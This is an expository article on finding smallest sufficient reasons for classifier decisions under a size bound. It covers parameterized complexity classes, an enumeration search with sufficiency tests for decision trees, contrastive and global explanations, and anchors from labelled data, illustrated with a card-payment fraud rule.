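# Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a classifier's decision by bounding its size

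## Sufficient reasons, their size, and the vocabulary of parameterized complexity

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes, for example loan applications into "grant" and "refuse". A sufficient reason for one of its decisions is a set of the input's features such that every input with the same values on those features gets the same decision. If a bank's model refuses every applicant who has a low income and an unpaid debt, then those two features are a sufficient reason for its decision to refuse an applicant who has both. Many researchers call such a set an abductive explanation.

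Every decision has a sufficient reason, since the complete set of features is always one. But readers can use only short ones, and finding a shortest one is computationally hard for many kinds of classifier, including some that look easy to read. One alternative is to fix a small number k and search only for reasons with at most k features, trying every feature set of that size or smaller. For some classifiers, this search takes polynomial time for each fixed k. Parameterized complexity addresses how far this method can be taken. This branch of complexity theory measures running time against both the length of the input and a second quantity, which here is k.

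### Classifiers on binary features

The standard definitions come from *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025), which uses binary features and two classes. An input assigns 0 or 1 to each of the n features, so there are 2^n possible inputs. A numerical quantity such as income is represented by one or more yes/no tests ("income above 30,000"). Using only two classes loses little generality. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that their hardness results hold for any number of classes, and that their algorithms for single models do too if the class of interest is renamed 1 and every other class 0. They leave open whether their algorithms for models that vote also extend to more classes.

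Because the features are restricted to yes/no tests, the definition of a sufficient reason ranges over all 2^n inputs, including impossible ones, such as an applicant whose income is above 50,000 but not above 30,000. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) extends the theory to features with constraints that rule out such inputs, and reduces the constrained case to the unconstrained one.

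Take a classifier that screens card payments on six binary features. It flags a payment if the account is new (N) and at least one of three warnings holds: a foreign card (F), a night-time purchase (T) or a large amount (L). It also flags a payment if the address mismatches (M) and there were repeated attempts (R). In symbols, the rule is

flag = (N and (F or T or L)) or (M and R).

The classifier flags 37 of the 64 possible payments. The payment to explain has none of the six features, so all its values are 0, and the classifier does not flag it.

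Different types of model can represent the same function. The choice matters because running times depend on the length of the model's description, and a function with a short description as one type of model may need a very long one as another.

A decision set consists of terms, each a conjunction of conditions such as "N=1 and F=1", together with a default class. An input gets the default class if no term applies to it, and the other class otherwise. For the payments, with "do not flag" as the default, four terms are enough: N=1 and F=1; N=1 and T=1; N=1 and L=1; M=1 and R=1.

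In a decision list, each rule has its own class, and the first rule from the top that applies determines the decision. The last rule has no conditions, so every input gets a class. A list for the payments could be: if M=1 and R=1, flag; else if N=0, do not flag; else if F=1, flag; else if T=1, flag; else if L=1, flag; else do not flag. The order matters because, with the second rule at the top, the list would not flag a payment from an old account with a mismatched address and repeated attempts.

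A decision tree has a feature at each inner node and a class at each leaf. An input starts at the root and follows the branch that matches its value at each node until it reaches a leaf. Suppose a tree for the payments has N at its root. If N=0, only the address rule can still apply, so the tree tests M and, if M=1, R, and flags the payment only if both are 1. If N=1, the tree tests F, then T, then L, and flags the payment as soon as one of them is 1. If all three are 0, the payment is still undecided, so the tree needs a second copy of the M-then-R test. The result has eight inner nodes and nine leaves, five of them labelled "flag". Because of such copying, a decision tree can be far larger than a decision set for the same function.

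A majority ensemble is a collection of models that assigns a class if more than half of its members vote for it. A random forest is such an ensemble made of decision trees. Three small trees reproduce the payment rule without repeating a test: one flags if N and a warning hold, one flags if M and R hold, and one has a single leaf and always flags. Since the third tree always supplies one of the two votes needed for a majority, the ensemble flags a payment exactly when at least one of the other two trees does.

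### Sufficient, contrastive and global

Let A be a set of features and e an input. A is a sufficient reason for the decision on e if every input that agrees with e on A gets the same decision as e. For the payment with six zeros, choosing A means holding some features at 0 and letting the others take any value. Some matching payment will still trigger a flag if N is free together with one of F, T and L, or if M and R are both free. To close off the first possibility, A must contain N or else all three of F, T and L. To close off the second, it must contain M or R. Combining the two choices gives four sets:

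- {N, M}
- {N, R}
- {F, T, L, M}
- {F, T, L, R}

None of these four sets stays sufficient if a feature is removed. Without N, the set {N, M} would no longer exclude a new account with a foreign card, and without M, it would no longer exclude a mismatched address with repeated attempts. Without L, the set {F, T, L, M} would no longer exclude a large payment from a new account. Adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, so there are many others. In all, 27 of the 64 feature sets are sufficient reasons, and each contains at least one of these four.

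The payment is a special case because its values are all 0. A decision list from Ordyniak and colleagues gives an example with mixed values. It has three features and four rules: if x=1 and y=1, class 0; else if x=0 and z=0, class 1; else if y=0 and z=1, class 0; else class 1. The input x=0, y=0, z=1 gets class 0 by the third rule. The set {y, z} is a sufficient reason, because with y=0 and z=1 neither of the first two rules can apply and the third always does. It is also the only sufficient reason with at most two features. For example, if only x and z are fixed, y can change to 1, and the last rule then assigns class 1.

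A contrastive explanation is instead a set of features whose values one can change, leaving all others alone, so that the decision changes. For the payment, {M, R} is one, since a mismatched address and repeated attempts would get it flagged. The others from which no feature can be dropped are {N, F}, {N, T} and {N, L}. In the three-feature list, {y} and {z} are each contrastive explanations.

Both notions concern one particular input, whereas a global sufficient reason is a partial assignment (a choice of values for some of the features) that forces a given class on every input matching it. "N=1 and F=1" is a global sufficient reason for flagging, and "N=0 and M=0" is one for not flagging. The second is also the set {N, M} written out with the payment's own values. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) draws the same distinction, treating forcing a class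 as a property of the whole classifier and the explanation as local when the assignment is also true of the input in question.

### Smallest and subset-minimal reasons

All four of the payment's listed reasons are subset-minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency. Only {N, M} and {N, R} are smallest, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features. A subset-minimal reason can be arbitrarily larger than a smallest one. If there were fifty warnings instead of three, {N, M} would still be a sufficient reason with two features, while the fifty warnings and M would form a subset-minimal reason with fifty-one.

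The features on the path that an input takes through a decision tree always form a sufficient reason, but not necessarily a smallest one. In the tree above, the path tests N and M. An equivalent tree that starts with F, T and L sends the same payment through F=0, T=0, L=0 and M=0 to a leaf, so its path gives {F, T, L, M}, a reason twice as long. The longer reason is also less informative, because it accounts for the decision on only four of the 64 payments, while {N, M} accounts for it on 16.

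Researchers do not always distinguish the smallest sufficient reasons from those that are only subset-minimal. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduce their explanations as the "smallest subset" of features that makes the rest irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only that no proper subset would suffice. They note that explanations of one decision can differ in length. In their university admissions example, the decision on an applicant with work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average has three such explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and grades.

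Complexity theory usually studies yes/no questions. For smallest reasons, the question is whether, given a classifier, an input and a number k, there is a sufficient reason with at most k features. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call this problem MinimumSufficientReason. For the payment, the answer is no at k=0 and k=1 and yes from k=2 on. Raising k from 0 one step at a time until the answer is yes gives the size of a smallest reason after at most n+1 questions. Finding a smallest reason is at least as hard as answering the yes/no question, so if the question is hard, finding a smallest reason is too.

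### P, NP, coNP and the level above

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains the problems in which every yes-answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP contains the problems in which every no-answer has such a certificate. For example, one payment with N=0 that the classifier flags is enough to refute the statement that {N} is a sufficient reason for the payment. Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains the problems that would be in NP if the algorithm checking the certificate could also solve any NP problem in a single step.

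The question of whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists fits this last description. One guesses a set of features and then checks that every input agreeing with the original on those features gets the same decision. For a general classifier, this check is a coNP problem. When it can be done in polynomial time, as it can for decision trees, the whole question is in NP.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most theorists believe that P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ are all different, so a proof that a problem is hard for NP or Σ₂ᵖ is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. For a single decision tree, finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but deciding whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features is NP-hard.

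### Running time with a parameter

NP-hardness concerns all inputs and all values of k together, so an NP-hard problem may still be tractable when k is small. Parameterized complexity attaches a number k, the parameter, to each problem instance and studies how the running time depends separately on k and on the instance's length n. Two kinds of dependence are considered favorable, one more than the other.

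A problem is in XP if some algorithm solves it in time n^f(k) for some computable function f. For each fixed k this is a polynomial, but its degree may grow with k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where the exponent c is the same for every k, though f may grow very fast. For example, a running time of n^k meets the definition of XP, and 2^k · n meets that of FPT.

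| n | k | n^k steps | 2^k · n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,200 |
| 200 | 5 | 320,000,000,000 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 10 | 10^20 | 102,400 |

At a billion steps a second, the two running times in the first row are ten seconds and about three millionths of a second. Doubling the number of features increases the first to more than five minutes and only doubles the second. Doubling k instead increases the first to some 3,200 years, while the second becomes 102,400 steps, which still take only about a ten-thousandth of a second.

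Theorists usually cannot prove that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, so they show instead that it is as hard as problems for which nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm. For this they use the classes W[1] and W[2], which contain the problems that translate into certain questions about logical circuits, where the parameter is the number of circuit inputs one may switch on. The translation may take f(k) · n^c time, and it must keep the new parameter below a bound that depends only on the old one. Without this bound, a small k could become a large one, and an algorithm that is fast only for small parameters would not help solve the original problem.

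The classes are easier to understand through two standard problems than through circuits. The standard hard problem for W[1] is Clique, the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. For W[2] it is Hitting Set, the problem of deciding whether some set of at most k elements shares at least one element with each set in a given family. Such a set is called a hitting set. In the payment example, {N, M} is a hitting set for the family {N, F}, {N, T}, {N, L}, {M, R}, and no single feature is. Trying all choices of k elements solves either problem in roughly n^k steps, so both are in XP. Showing that a problem is W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard means showing that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for Clique or Hitting Set, respectively.

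The classes form the chain FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ XP. Rümmele (2012) explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that FPT is provably smaller than XP but only conjectured to be smaller than W[1]. The conjecture has good support, because if FPT and W[1] were equal, the Exponential Time Hypothesis would fail. Under this hypothesis, the satisfiability of formulas with three literals per clause cannot be decided in time less than exponential in the number of variables.

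A W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard problem may still have an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for each fixed k. Hardness at a fixed size is worse, because the problem stays NP-hard or coNP-hard even with k set to some constant. An XP algorithm would solve that restricted problem in polynomial time, so none can exist unless P = NP. Rümmele's example is the satisfiability of logical formulas, with the length of the longest clause as the parameter. This problem is NP-complete even when clauses have at most three literals. If the parameter is instead the number of clauses, there is an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in that number, so the difficulty of a problem for small parameter values can depend on which parameter is chosen.

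### How explanation size became a parameter

The idea behind sufficient reasons is older than machine learning. In the theory of Boolean functions, an implicant is a partial assignment that forces the function to be true, and a prime implicant is one that would no longer do so if any part of it were dropped. Engineers used prime implicants to simplify circuits and to find the smallest combinations of events that could make a system fail, and artificial intelligence researchers used them to diagnose faults. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* notes the familiar complaint that prime implicants may become too long to understand when there are many variables.

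Size was first used as a parameter in a neighbouring field, logic-based abduction, which looks for causes that would explain an observation. Given a theory, a set of hypotheses and a set of observed facts, the task is to select hypotheses that are consistent with the theory and, together with it, imply the facts. Fellows, Pfandler and colleagues (2012) analysed this problem under a range of parameters in *The Parameterized Complexity of Abduction*. Their co-author Rümmele gives the full results in his thesis, including those for a version that allows at most k hypotheses. With k as the parameter, that version is W[2]-complete if every clause of the theory has at most two literals. For Horn theories, whose clauses have at most one positive literal, it is W[P]-complete, and W[P] lies above W[2] but inside XP. With unrestricted formulas, the problem is intractable even when there are no hypotheses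 to choose from.

Sufficient reasons are a special case of abduction, which is why they are also called "abductive explanations". The theory describes the classifier, the hypotheses are the feature values of the input, and the observed fact is the decision. Any selection of those values is consistent with the theory, because the input itself satisfies the theory, so the selection only has to imply the decision. The 2012 results sorted theories by the form of their clauses, so they did not cover how complexity depends on the type of classifier.

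Shih and colleagues brought prime implicants to classifiers in 2018. They started with Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features and compare it with a threshold. They compiled these into decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. From the diagrams they computed the subset-minimal sufficient reasons defined above, which they called prime-implicant explanations. One of their classifiers predicted the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its decision for one Republican had 30 such explanations, and the two shortest had nine votes each. Across all possible decisions, the classifier had 506 explanations, with nine to 13 votes each.

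They also identified a case in which a shortest explanation is easy to find. A classifier is monotone if switching a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a positive decision into a negative one, as with the payment rule. For a monotone classifier represented as an ordered decision diagram, their results make it possible to find a shortest explanation in time linear in the size of the diagram. However, compiling even a naive Bayes classifier, the simplest kind of Bayesian network classifier, into such a diagram is NP-hard.

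Two years later Barceló and colleagues proposed using computational complexity to measure interpretability. They called one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering the question is provably easier for the first class under the usual assumptions. MinimumSufficientReason was one of their questions, and its complexity differed widely across the three classes of models they compared. It is in P for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. It is NP-complete for free binary decision diagrams, a generalization of decision trees in which no path tests a feature twice, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer neural networks. The order was different for contrastive explanations, where finding a smallest change that flips the decision takes polynomial time for both perceptrons and diagrams and is NP-complete only for the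 networks. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) counts the work among the earliest complexity studies of both kinds of explanation. Barceló and colleagues did not claim that theirs was the right notion of interpretability. They also used parameterized complexity to compare shallow networks with deep ones, but they treated k as part of the input and did not ask what happens when it is small.

Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider (2023), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations*, asked this question about a slightly different object, the anchor. They treated the classifier as a black box known only through a sample of classified inputs. An anchor for an input is a set of features such that every sampled input of another class differs from it on at least one of them. This is weaker than a sufficient reason. If every flagged payment in a log of card payments came from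 a new account, {N} would be an anchor for the payment with six zeros, even though a payment from an old account with M=1 and R=1 would be flagged. They proved that finding an anchor of at most k features, parameterized by k, is in XP but is W[2]-hard by a direct reduction from Hitting Set. They also examined all 32 combinations of five parameters and found that 22 make the problem fixed-parameter tractable.

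The next step was to give the algorithm the classifier itself. In the 2024 conference version of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues adopted this setting from Barceló and colleagues and added explanation size as a parameter, for decision trees, decision sets, decision lists, decision diagrams and majority ensembles of each. They treated abductive explanations, prime-implicant explanations and sufficient reasons as corresponding notions. The correspondence is loose in one respect, because their definition, like that of Barceló and colleagues, does not require minimality and leaves it to the problem statement. The first part of the extended version, from November 2025, covers trees, sets, lists and their ensembles. It counts 2,304 combinations of model, explanation type and parameters, and derives most of its hardness results from two general properties of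 a model class, both concerning how easily its models can encode a family of sets.

Two 2026 papers study small explanations that are not required to hold with certainty. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, give fixed-parameter algorithms for finding minimum-size explanations that may fail with a controlled probability, for decision trees, decision sets and decision lists. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, take the size limit k as one of three parameters and look for a single set of at most k features that predicts a classifier's decisions well on average over all inputs. This set, which they call a global explanation, is not a global sufficient reason, because it assigns no values to its features and forces no class.

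## Searching all feature sets up to a size bound

The most direct way to find a smallest sufficient reason is to try feature sets in order of size, up to the bound k, and stop at the first one that fixes the decision. For each set, the search runs a sufficiency test, which decides whether the set is a sufficient reason. The total time is at most the number of sets of size up to k multiplied by the time for one test.

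### The algorithm and its proof

The search takes a classifier with n features, an input e and a size bound k of at most n.

1. Start with size s = 0.
2. List every set of exactly s features.
3. Run the sufficiency test on each set in the list. As soon as a set passes, output it and stop.
4. If no set in the list passes and s is smaller than k, add 1 to s and go back to step 2.
5. If no set in the list passes and s equals k, answer "no": e has no sufficient reason with at most k features.

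The only set of size 0 is the empty set, which passes only if the classifier puts all inputs in the same class.

Suppose the search outputs a set A with s features. A passed the test, so it is a sufficient reason. The search reached size s only after every smaller set had failed, so A is a smallest sufficient reason. If the search ends at step 5, every set of at most k features has failed, and the answer "no" is correct. With k = n the search always outputs a set, because the set of all features passes.

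Ordyniak and colleagues published this enumeration for decision trees in July 2024 to prove that finding a reason with at most k features is in XP. They don't specify an order for checking the sets, since finding any sufficient set of at most k features is enough to answer yes. Checking smaller sets first takes no extra time, and the first sufficient set found is then a smallest reason.

To decide only whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists, one can test just the sets of exactly k features, because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added. This saves little work, since most of the sets with at most k features have exactly k. With 100 features and k = 5, about 75 million of the 79 million sets have exactly five. A set found this way may also be far from the smallest. For the payment with six zeros and k = 4, the search could return {F, T, L, M} and miss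 {N, M}.

### Testing one set on a decision tree

For a decision tree, we can test whether a set A of features is a sufficient reason by deleting every branch that contradicts the value in e of a feature in A. A is a sufficient reason if and only if every leaf still reachable from the root has the class of e. The test takes one walk through the tree, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

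The test is correct because an input that agrees with e on A follows only branches that survive the deletion. If no leaf of the other class survives, no such input can get that class. If one does survive, we can construct a counterexample by taking the values of e for the features in A, the values that the path to that leaf requires for its other features, and any values for the rest. This fails only if the path tests the same feature twice and requires a different value each time, because then no input can follow it. Ordyniak and colleagues therefore assume a tree without such paths, which one can obtain from any tree in polynomial time.

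*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the same condition path by path. For every path that leads to another class, at least one fixed feature must have a value that the path does not allow. This form of the test also covers features with more than two values.

In the payments tree, N is at the root, and the N=0 side tests only M and R. Testing {N} means deleting the N=1 side. The leaf for M=1 and R=1 remains on the N=0 side, and its class is "flag", so {N} fails. Testing {N, M} means also deleting the M=1 branch. Only the leaf for N=0 and M=0 remains, and its class is "do not flag", so {N, M} passes.

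For this payment, there are 22 sets of at most two features. The empty set fails because the tree has leaves of both classes. All six single features fail, because fixing N leaves the address rule undecided, and fixing any other feature leaves N and at least two of the warnings free. Of the 15 pairs, the ten without N fail because N and at least one warning are still free. The pairs {N, F}, {N, T} and {N, L} fail because M and R are free. Only {N, M} and {N, R} pass. If the search takes the features in the order N, F, T, L, M, R, it stops at {N, M} after 11 tests. In the worst order, it needs 21.

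The search can also find a smaller reason than the one given by an input's path. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) includes a small textbook tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips a post. The tree predicts "skips" if the post is long. If the post is short, it predicts "reads" for a new thread, and for a follow-up it predicts "reads" only if the author is known. A short follow-up by a known author gets "reads", and its path tests all three features. Two paths lead to "skips": one requires a long post, the other a short follow-up by an unknown author. Fixing the length rules out the first, and fixing the author rules out the second. The search tries the empty set, the three single features and the pair of length and thread, all of which fail. On the sixth test it finds the pair of length and author, which leaves out the thread because it is irrelevant here,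 although the path tests it.

### The number of sets and the running time

The number of sets with at most k of the n features is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k). This sum is at most (n+1)^k, because we can produce every such set by filling k slots, each with one of the n features or a blank, and there are (n+1)^k ways to fill them. If testing one set takes time t, the whole search takes at most about (n+1)^k · t. For a decision tree, t is proportional to the size of the tree, so the search runs in polynomial time for each fixed k.

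The bound is too high because it counts each set of k features k! times, once for every order in which they can fill the slots. When n is much larger than k, the number of sets is closer to n^k divided by k!. For n = 100 and k = 5, the bound is 10.5 billion and the true number is 79 million. Dividing by k! makes the count much smaller but leaves k in the exponent, and whether a better algorithm could remove it is a separate question.

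The following table gives the exact or rounded number of feature sets and the time needed to test them all at a million tests a second, a realistic rate for a small decision tree on an ordinary computer.

| Features (n) | Bound (k) | Sets to test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1,351 | about 1 millisecond |
| 100 | 5 | 79 million | 79 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | 19 trillion | 225 days |
| 784 | 5 | 2.45 trillion | 28 days |

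The last row is for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white. The times are for a search that finds no sufficient reason, or finds one only in the last set it tests. If the image has a sufficient reason with two pixels, the search finds it after at most 307,721 tests, in about a third of a second. The tests are independent, so one can divide them among many processors. A thousand processors would reduce the 28 days to about 41 minutes, but they would still be far too few for k = 10, where the same image has more than 10^22 sets.

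The rate of a million tests a second matters as much as the number of sets. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, ran the search on neural additive models, networks whose output is a sum of parts that each depend on only some of the features. Each test called a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the free features alters the decision. On two datasets with eight features, the search finished for every input, with median times of 41 and 6.5 seconds. Within the time limit, it finished for 14 of 61 inputs on heart-disease data with 13 features, and for none of 200 inputs on credit data with 20 features.

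That experiment involved few sets. The 14 reasons for the heart-disease data had 2.07 features on average, and 13 features have only 92 subsets of size two or less. The median time was 2,784 seconds, or at least half a minute per test. At a million tests a second, a search could check every subset of 20 features in about one second. For some classifiers, deciding whether a single set is sufficient is coNP-hard.

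### Global reasons and contrastive explanations

Ordyniak and colleagues adapt the search to two other kinds of explanation. One is the global sufficient reason, which explains a class rather than a particular input, so the search must choose the features' values as well as the features. For each set of j features, it tests all 2^j assignments of 0 and 1. For a decision tree, the test deletes the branches that contradict the assignment and checks whether only leaves of the desired class remain. The total time is at most 2^k · n^k multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the tree, so this problem is also in XP.

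For the payments, there are 73 partial assignments to at most two of the six features, of which one is empty, 12 set one feature and 60 set two. Four of the 60 force a flag (N=1 with F=1, T=1 or L=1, and M=1 with R=1), and two prevent one (N=0 with M=0 or with R=0). None of the 13 smaller assignments forces either class. For 100 features and k = 5, there are about 2.5 billion partial assignments. Testing them at a million a second takes 41 minutes, compared with 79 seconds for the local search. For the image with 784 pixels, the time increases from 28 days to about two and a half years. Ordyniak and colleagues also define a global contrastive explanation, a partial assignment that rules out a given class. With two classes, ruling out one is the same as forcing the other, so the same search finds both kinds of explanation.

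Contrastive explanations for a single input are easier. Checking a set A of features directly could mean trying up to 2^|A| combinations of values. But a search for a smallest contrastive explanation only needs to flip all the features in A together and evaluate the classifier once for each set A.

To prove this, let A be a smallest contrastive explanation for e. Then some input e′ gets a different class from e and differs from e only on features in A. Let B be the set of features on which e′ and e differ. B is a subset of A, and it is also a contrastive explanation, because changing exactly the features in B turns e into e′. No contrastive explanation has fewer features than A, so B equals A. Therefore e′ differs from e on every feature in A, and because the features are binary, e′ is e with all of A flipped.

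A search in order of increasing size can therefore flip each set once and stop at the first change of class. Every set whose flip changes the class is a contrastive explanation, and by the argument above, the search cannot miss a smallest one. For the payment, none of the six single flips changes the class, so the search stops at one of the four pairs that trigger a flag, such as {M, R}.

The single evaluation does not decide whether an arbitrary set is a contrastive explanation. In the three-feature decision list of the previous section, the input x=0, y=0, z=1 gets class 0. The set {x, y} is a contrastive explanation, because changing y alone gives class 1. But flipping both x and y triggers the first rule of the list (if x=1 and y=1, class 0), so the class stays the same. This does not affect the search, because it tests the smaller set {y} first. If features have d values rather than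 two, each changed feature can take d−1 new values, so the search needs up to (d−1)^k evaluations per set.

This variant uses only the classifier's output on particular inputs, so it works for every classifier that can be evaluated in polynomial time, including neural networks and large ensembles. It is unnecessary for a single decision tree, because one can count, for each leaf of the other class, the features on its path whose required values differ from those of e, and take the leaf with the lowest count.

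### Searching a table of labelled examples

When only a table of inputs and their classes is available, the goal is to find an anchor instead. An anchor for a row x is a set A of features such that every row of another class differs from x on at least one feature in A. The coverage of A is the number of other rows that have the same class as x and agree with x on all of A. Minimum Anchor, which Ordyniak and colleagues defined in 2023, is the problem of deciding whether x has an anchor with at most k features and coverage of at least c, for given numbers k and c.

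The coverage requirement excludes anchors that are formally correct but useless. For example, if a log of card payments includes a unique transaction number, that feature alone is an anchor for every payment because no other row shares its value, but its coverage is 0.

The features in the table can have any number of values, but the search only checks whether a row has the same value as x for each feature. We can therefore write 0 for "same as x" and 1 for "different", as in the following example from the 2023 paper, which has seven rows besides x.

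| Row | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | same |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | same |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | same |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | other |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | other |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | other |

A set of features is an anchor if each of rows 5, 6 and 7 has a 1 in at least one of the set's columns. Only column f6 has a 1 in all three rows, so {f6} is the only anchor with one feature. Only row 2 agrees with x on f6, so {f6} has coverage 1. The set {f1, f3} is also an anchor, and it has coverage 4 because all four rows of the same class as x agree with x on both features. With k = 1, the answer to Minimum Anchor is yes for c = 1 and no for c = 2. With k = 2, the answer is yes for c up to 4.

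The search tries every set of at most k features and compares each with the table. Each comparison reads at most k entries per row, so the total time is on the order of |F|^k · |E| · k, where |F| is the number of features and |E| the number of rows. For 100 features, k = 5 and 10,000 rows, the search reads up to 50,000 entries for each of about 79 million sets, or about four trillion in total. At a billion entries a second, this takes a little over an hour. In practice the search is often faster, because it can reject a set as soon as it finds a row of another class that agrees with x on those features. Much faster algorithms also exist for tables with certain restrictions on their structure.

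Testing only the sets with exactly k features does not work for Minimum Anchor when c is greater than 0. Adding a feature to an anchor leaves it an anchor but can reduce its coverage. In the example, adding f6 to {f1, f3} reduces the coverage from 4 to 1. A small anchor may therefore meet the coverage requirement even if no larger set containing it does, so the search has to go through every size.

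### How to judge the answer

If a set passes an exact sufficiency test, the classifier is guaranteed to make the same decision on every input that shares those feature values. This covers all 2^n possible inputs, including those nobody has seen. A "no" at bound k proves that every sufficient reason for this decision has at least k+1 features. A reason still exists, and the smallest could have anywhere from k+1 to all n features.

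Removing features from the complete set gives an upper limit on the size of a smallest reason. The procedure tries each feature in turn and removes it if the remaining set is still sufficient. This takes n tests and ends with a subset-minimal reason. If the search has found no sufficient set of k or fewer features and the procedure ends with k+1 features, that reason is a smallest one. The result depends on the order of removal. For the payment, the order N, F, T, L, M, R ends with {F, T, L, R}, and the reverse order ends with {N, M}. It makes sense to run this procedure first, since the search then needs to consider only sets smaller than the reason already found.

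Both guarantees require a test that always gives the right answer. If a verifier times out on some sets and the search counts these as failures, any set the search returns is still sufficient, but it may not be a smallest one. A "no" then means only that the verifier could not confirm that any set of at most k features is sufficient.

Suppose the classes in the table are those that the classifier assigned. If the search finds no anchor with at most k features when c is 0, the classifier has no sufficient reason that small either, because every sufficient reason is an anchor. If A is a sufficient reason for x, every input that agrees with x on A gets the same class as x, so every row with another class must differ from x somewhere on A. But an anchor need not be a sufficient reason, and a smallest anchor can be smaller than any sufficient reason.

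Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give an example with four binary features and a classifier that assigns class 1 if f1 and f2 are both 1 or f3 and f4 are both 1. For the input with four ones, the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {f1, f2} and {f3, f4}. In a dataset of six rows, only two rows have f1=1, and both have class 1, so {f1} is an anchor. This is possible only because the dataset has no row with f1=1 and f2=0, and the classifier assigns class 0 to the input with f1=1 and three zeros. They conclude that explanations from a dataset are valid only for the instances in it. Explanations from the heuristic tools LIME and Anchor are similarly limited and hold only in the neighbourhood of the input, according to *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019).

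Reasons drawn from a table can even contradict each other. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) describes how one instance may match the reasons for two different classes. Cooper and Amgoud give an example. If the table contains no platypus, "it milks its young" can be the reason for classifying a mouse as a mammal, and "it lays eggs" the reason for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal, but a platypus matches both. True sufficient reasons cannot conflict in this way, because the classifier would have to put the platypus in both classes.

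If the rows are a random sample, they do support a statistical conclusion about other inputs. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, turn each feature set into a rule that predicts the class of x for every input agreeing with x on the set, and the other class for every other input. There are at most about n^k such rules with up to k features. By a standard result of learning theory, the rule that makes the fewest errors on the sample is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than ε worse on new inputs than the best rule of that size, provided that the number of rows is at least

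(2/ε²) · (k ln n + ln(2/δ)).

For 100 features and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 21,400 rows when k = 5 and about 39,800 when k = 10. The number of rules enters the formula only through its logarithm, so raising k from 5 to 10 requires moderately more data, while the time for an exhaustive search grows from 79 seconds to 225 days.

This is a guarantee about the rule's errors over all inputs. Koriche and colleagues use it to bound how often the class changes among inputs that agree with x on the chosen features, but they stress that the bound holds only on average over x and can fail for a particular input. They tested the method on neural networks trained on 25 datasets, using 1,000 labelled inputs, k = 5 and a constraint solver in place of exhaustive search. On 20 of the datasets, fewer than 20% of the inputs that matched the chosen features got a different class from x. This share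 averaged 2% for a dataset of iris flowers and 66% for one of tumours.

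## Which classifiers the search can handle, and which defeat it even at size zero

The size-bounded search runs the sufficiency test once for every feature set it tries, so it takes polynomial time for fixed k only if each test does. For a decision tree, the test takes one walk through the tree. Other classifiers need other methods, and for some of them no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP.

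For most kinds of classifier, the difficulty of the search depends on how hard it is to tell whether a model is constant, meaning that it puts all inputs in the same class. Fixing the features in A at their values in the input e turns the classifier into a smaller one on the remaining features, and A is a sufficient reason exactly when this smaller classifier is constant. The smaller classifier is usually of the same kind as the original. In a decision tree, fixing features removes branches. In a decision set, it removes the terms that contradict the fixed values and shortens the others. In a perceptron, it only shifts the threshold.

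If a fast algorithm can recognize constant models of a given kind, it can also be used to test any feature set quickly, so the search is in XP. If no such algorithm exists, the search is intractable even at k = 0, because the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the classifier is constant. Ordyniak and colleagues derive many of their hardness results from this equivalence. It also holds for global sufficient reasons, because the empty partial assignment forces a class only if every input gets that class.

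### Diagrams, perceptrons and monotone classifiers

In a binary decision diagram, the two copies of the M-then-R test in the payments tree can merge into one, leaving six inner nodes instead of eight. The deletion test for trees also works on these diagrams, and Barceló and colleagues show that it takes linear time if the diagram is free, meaning that no path tests a feature twice.

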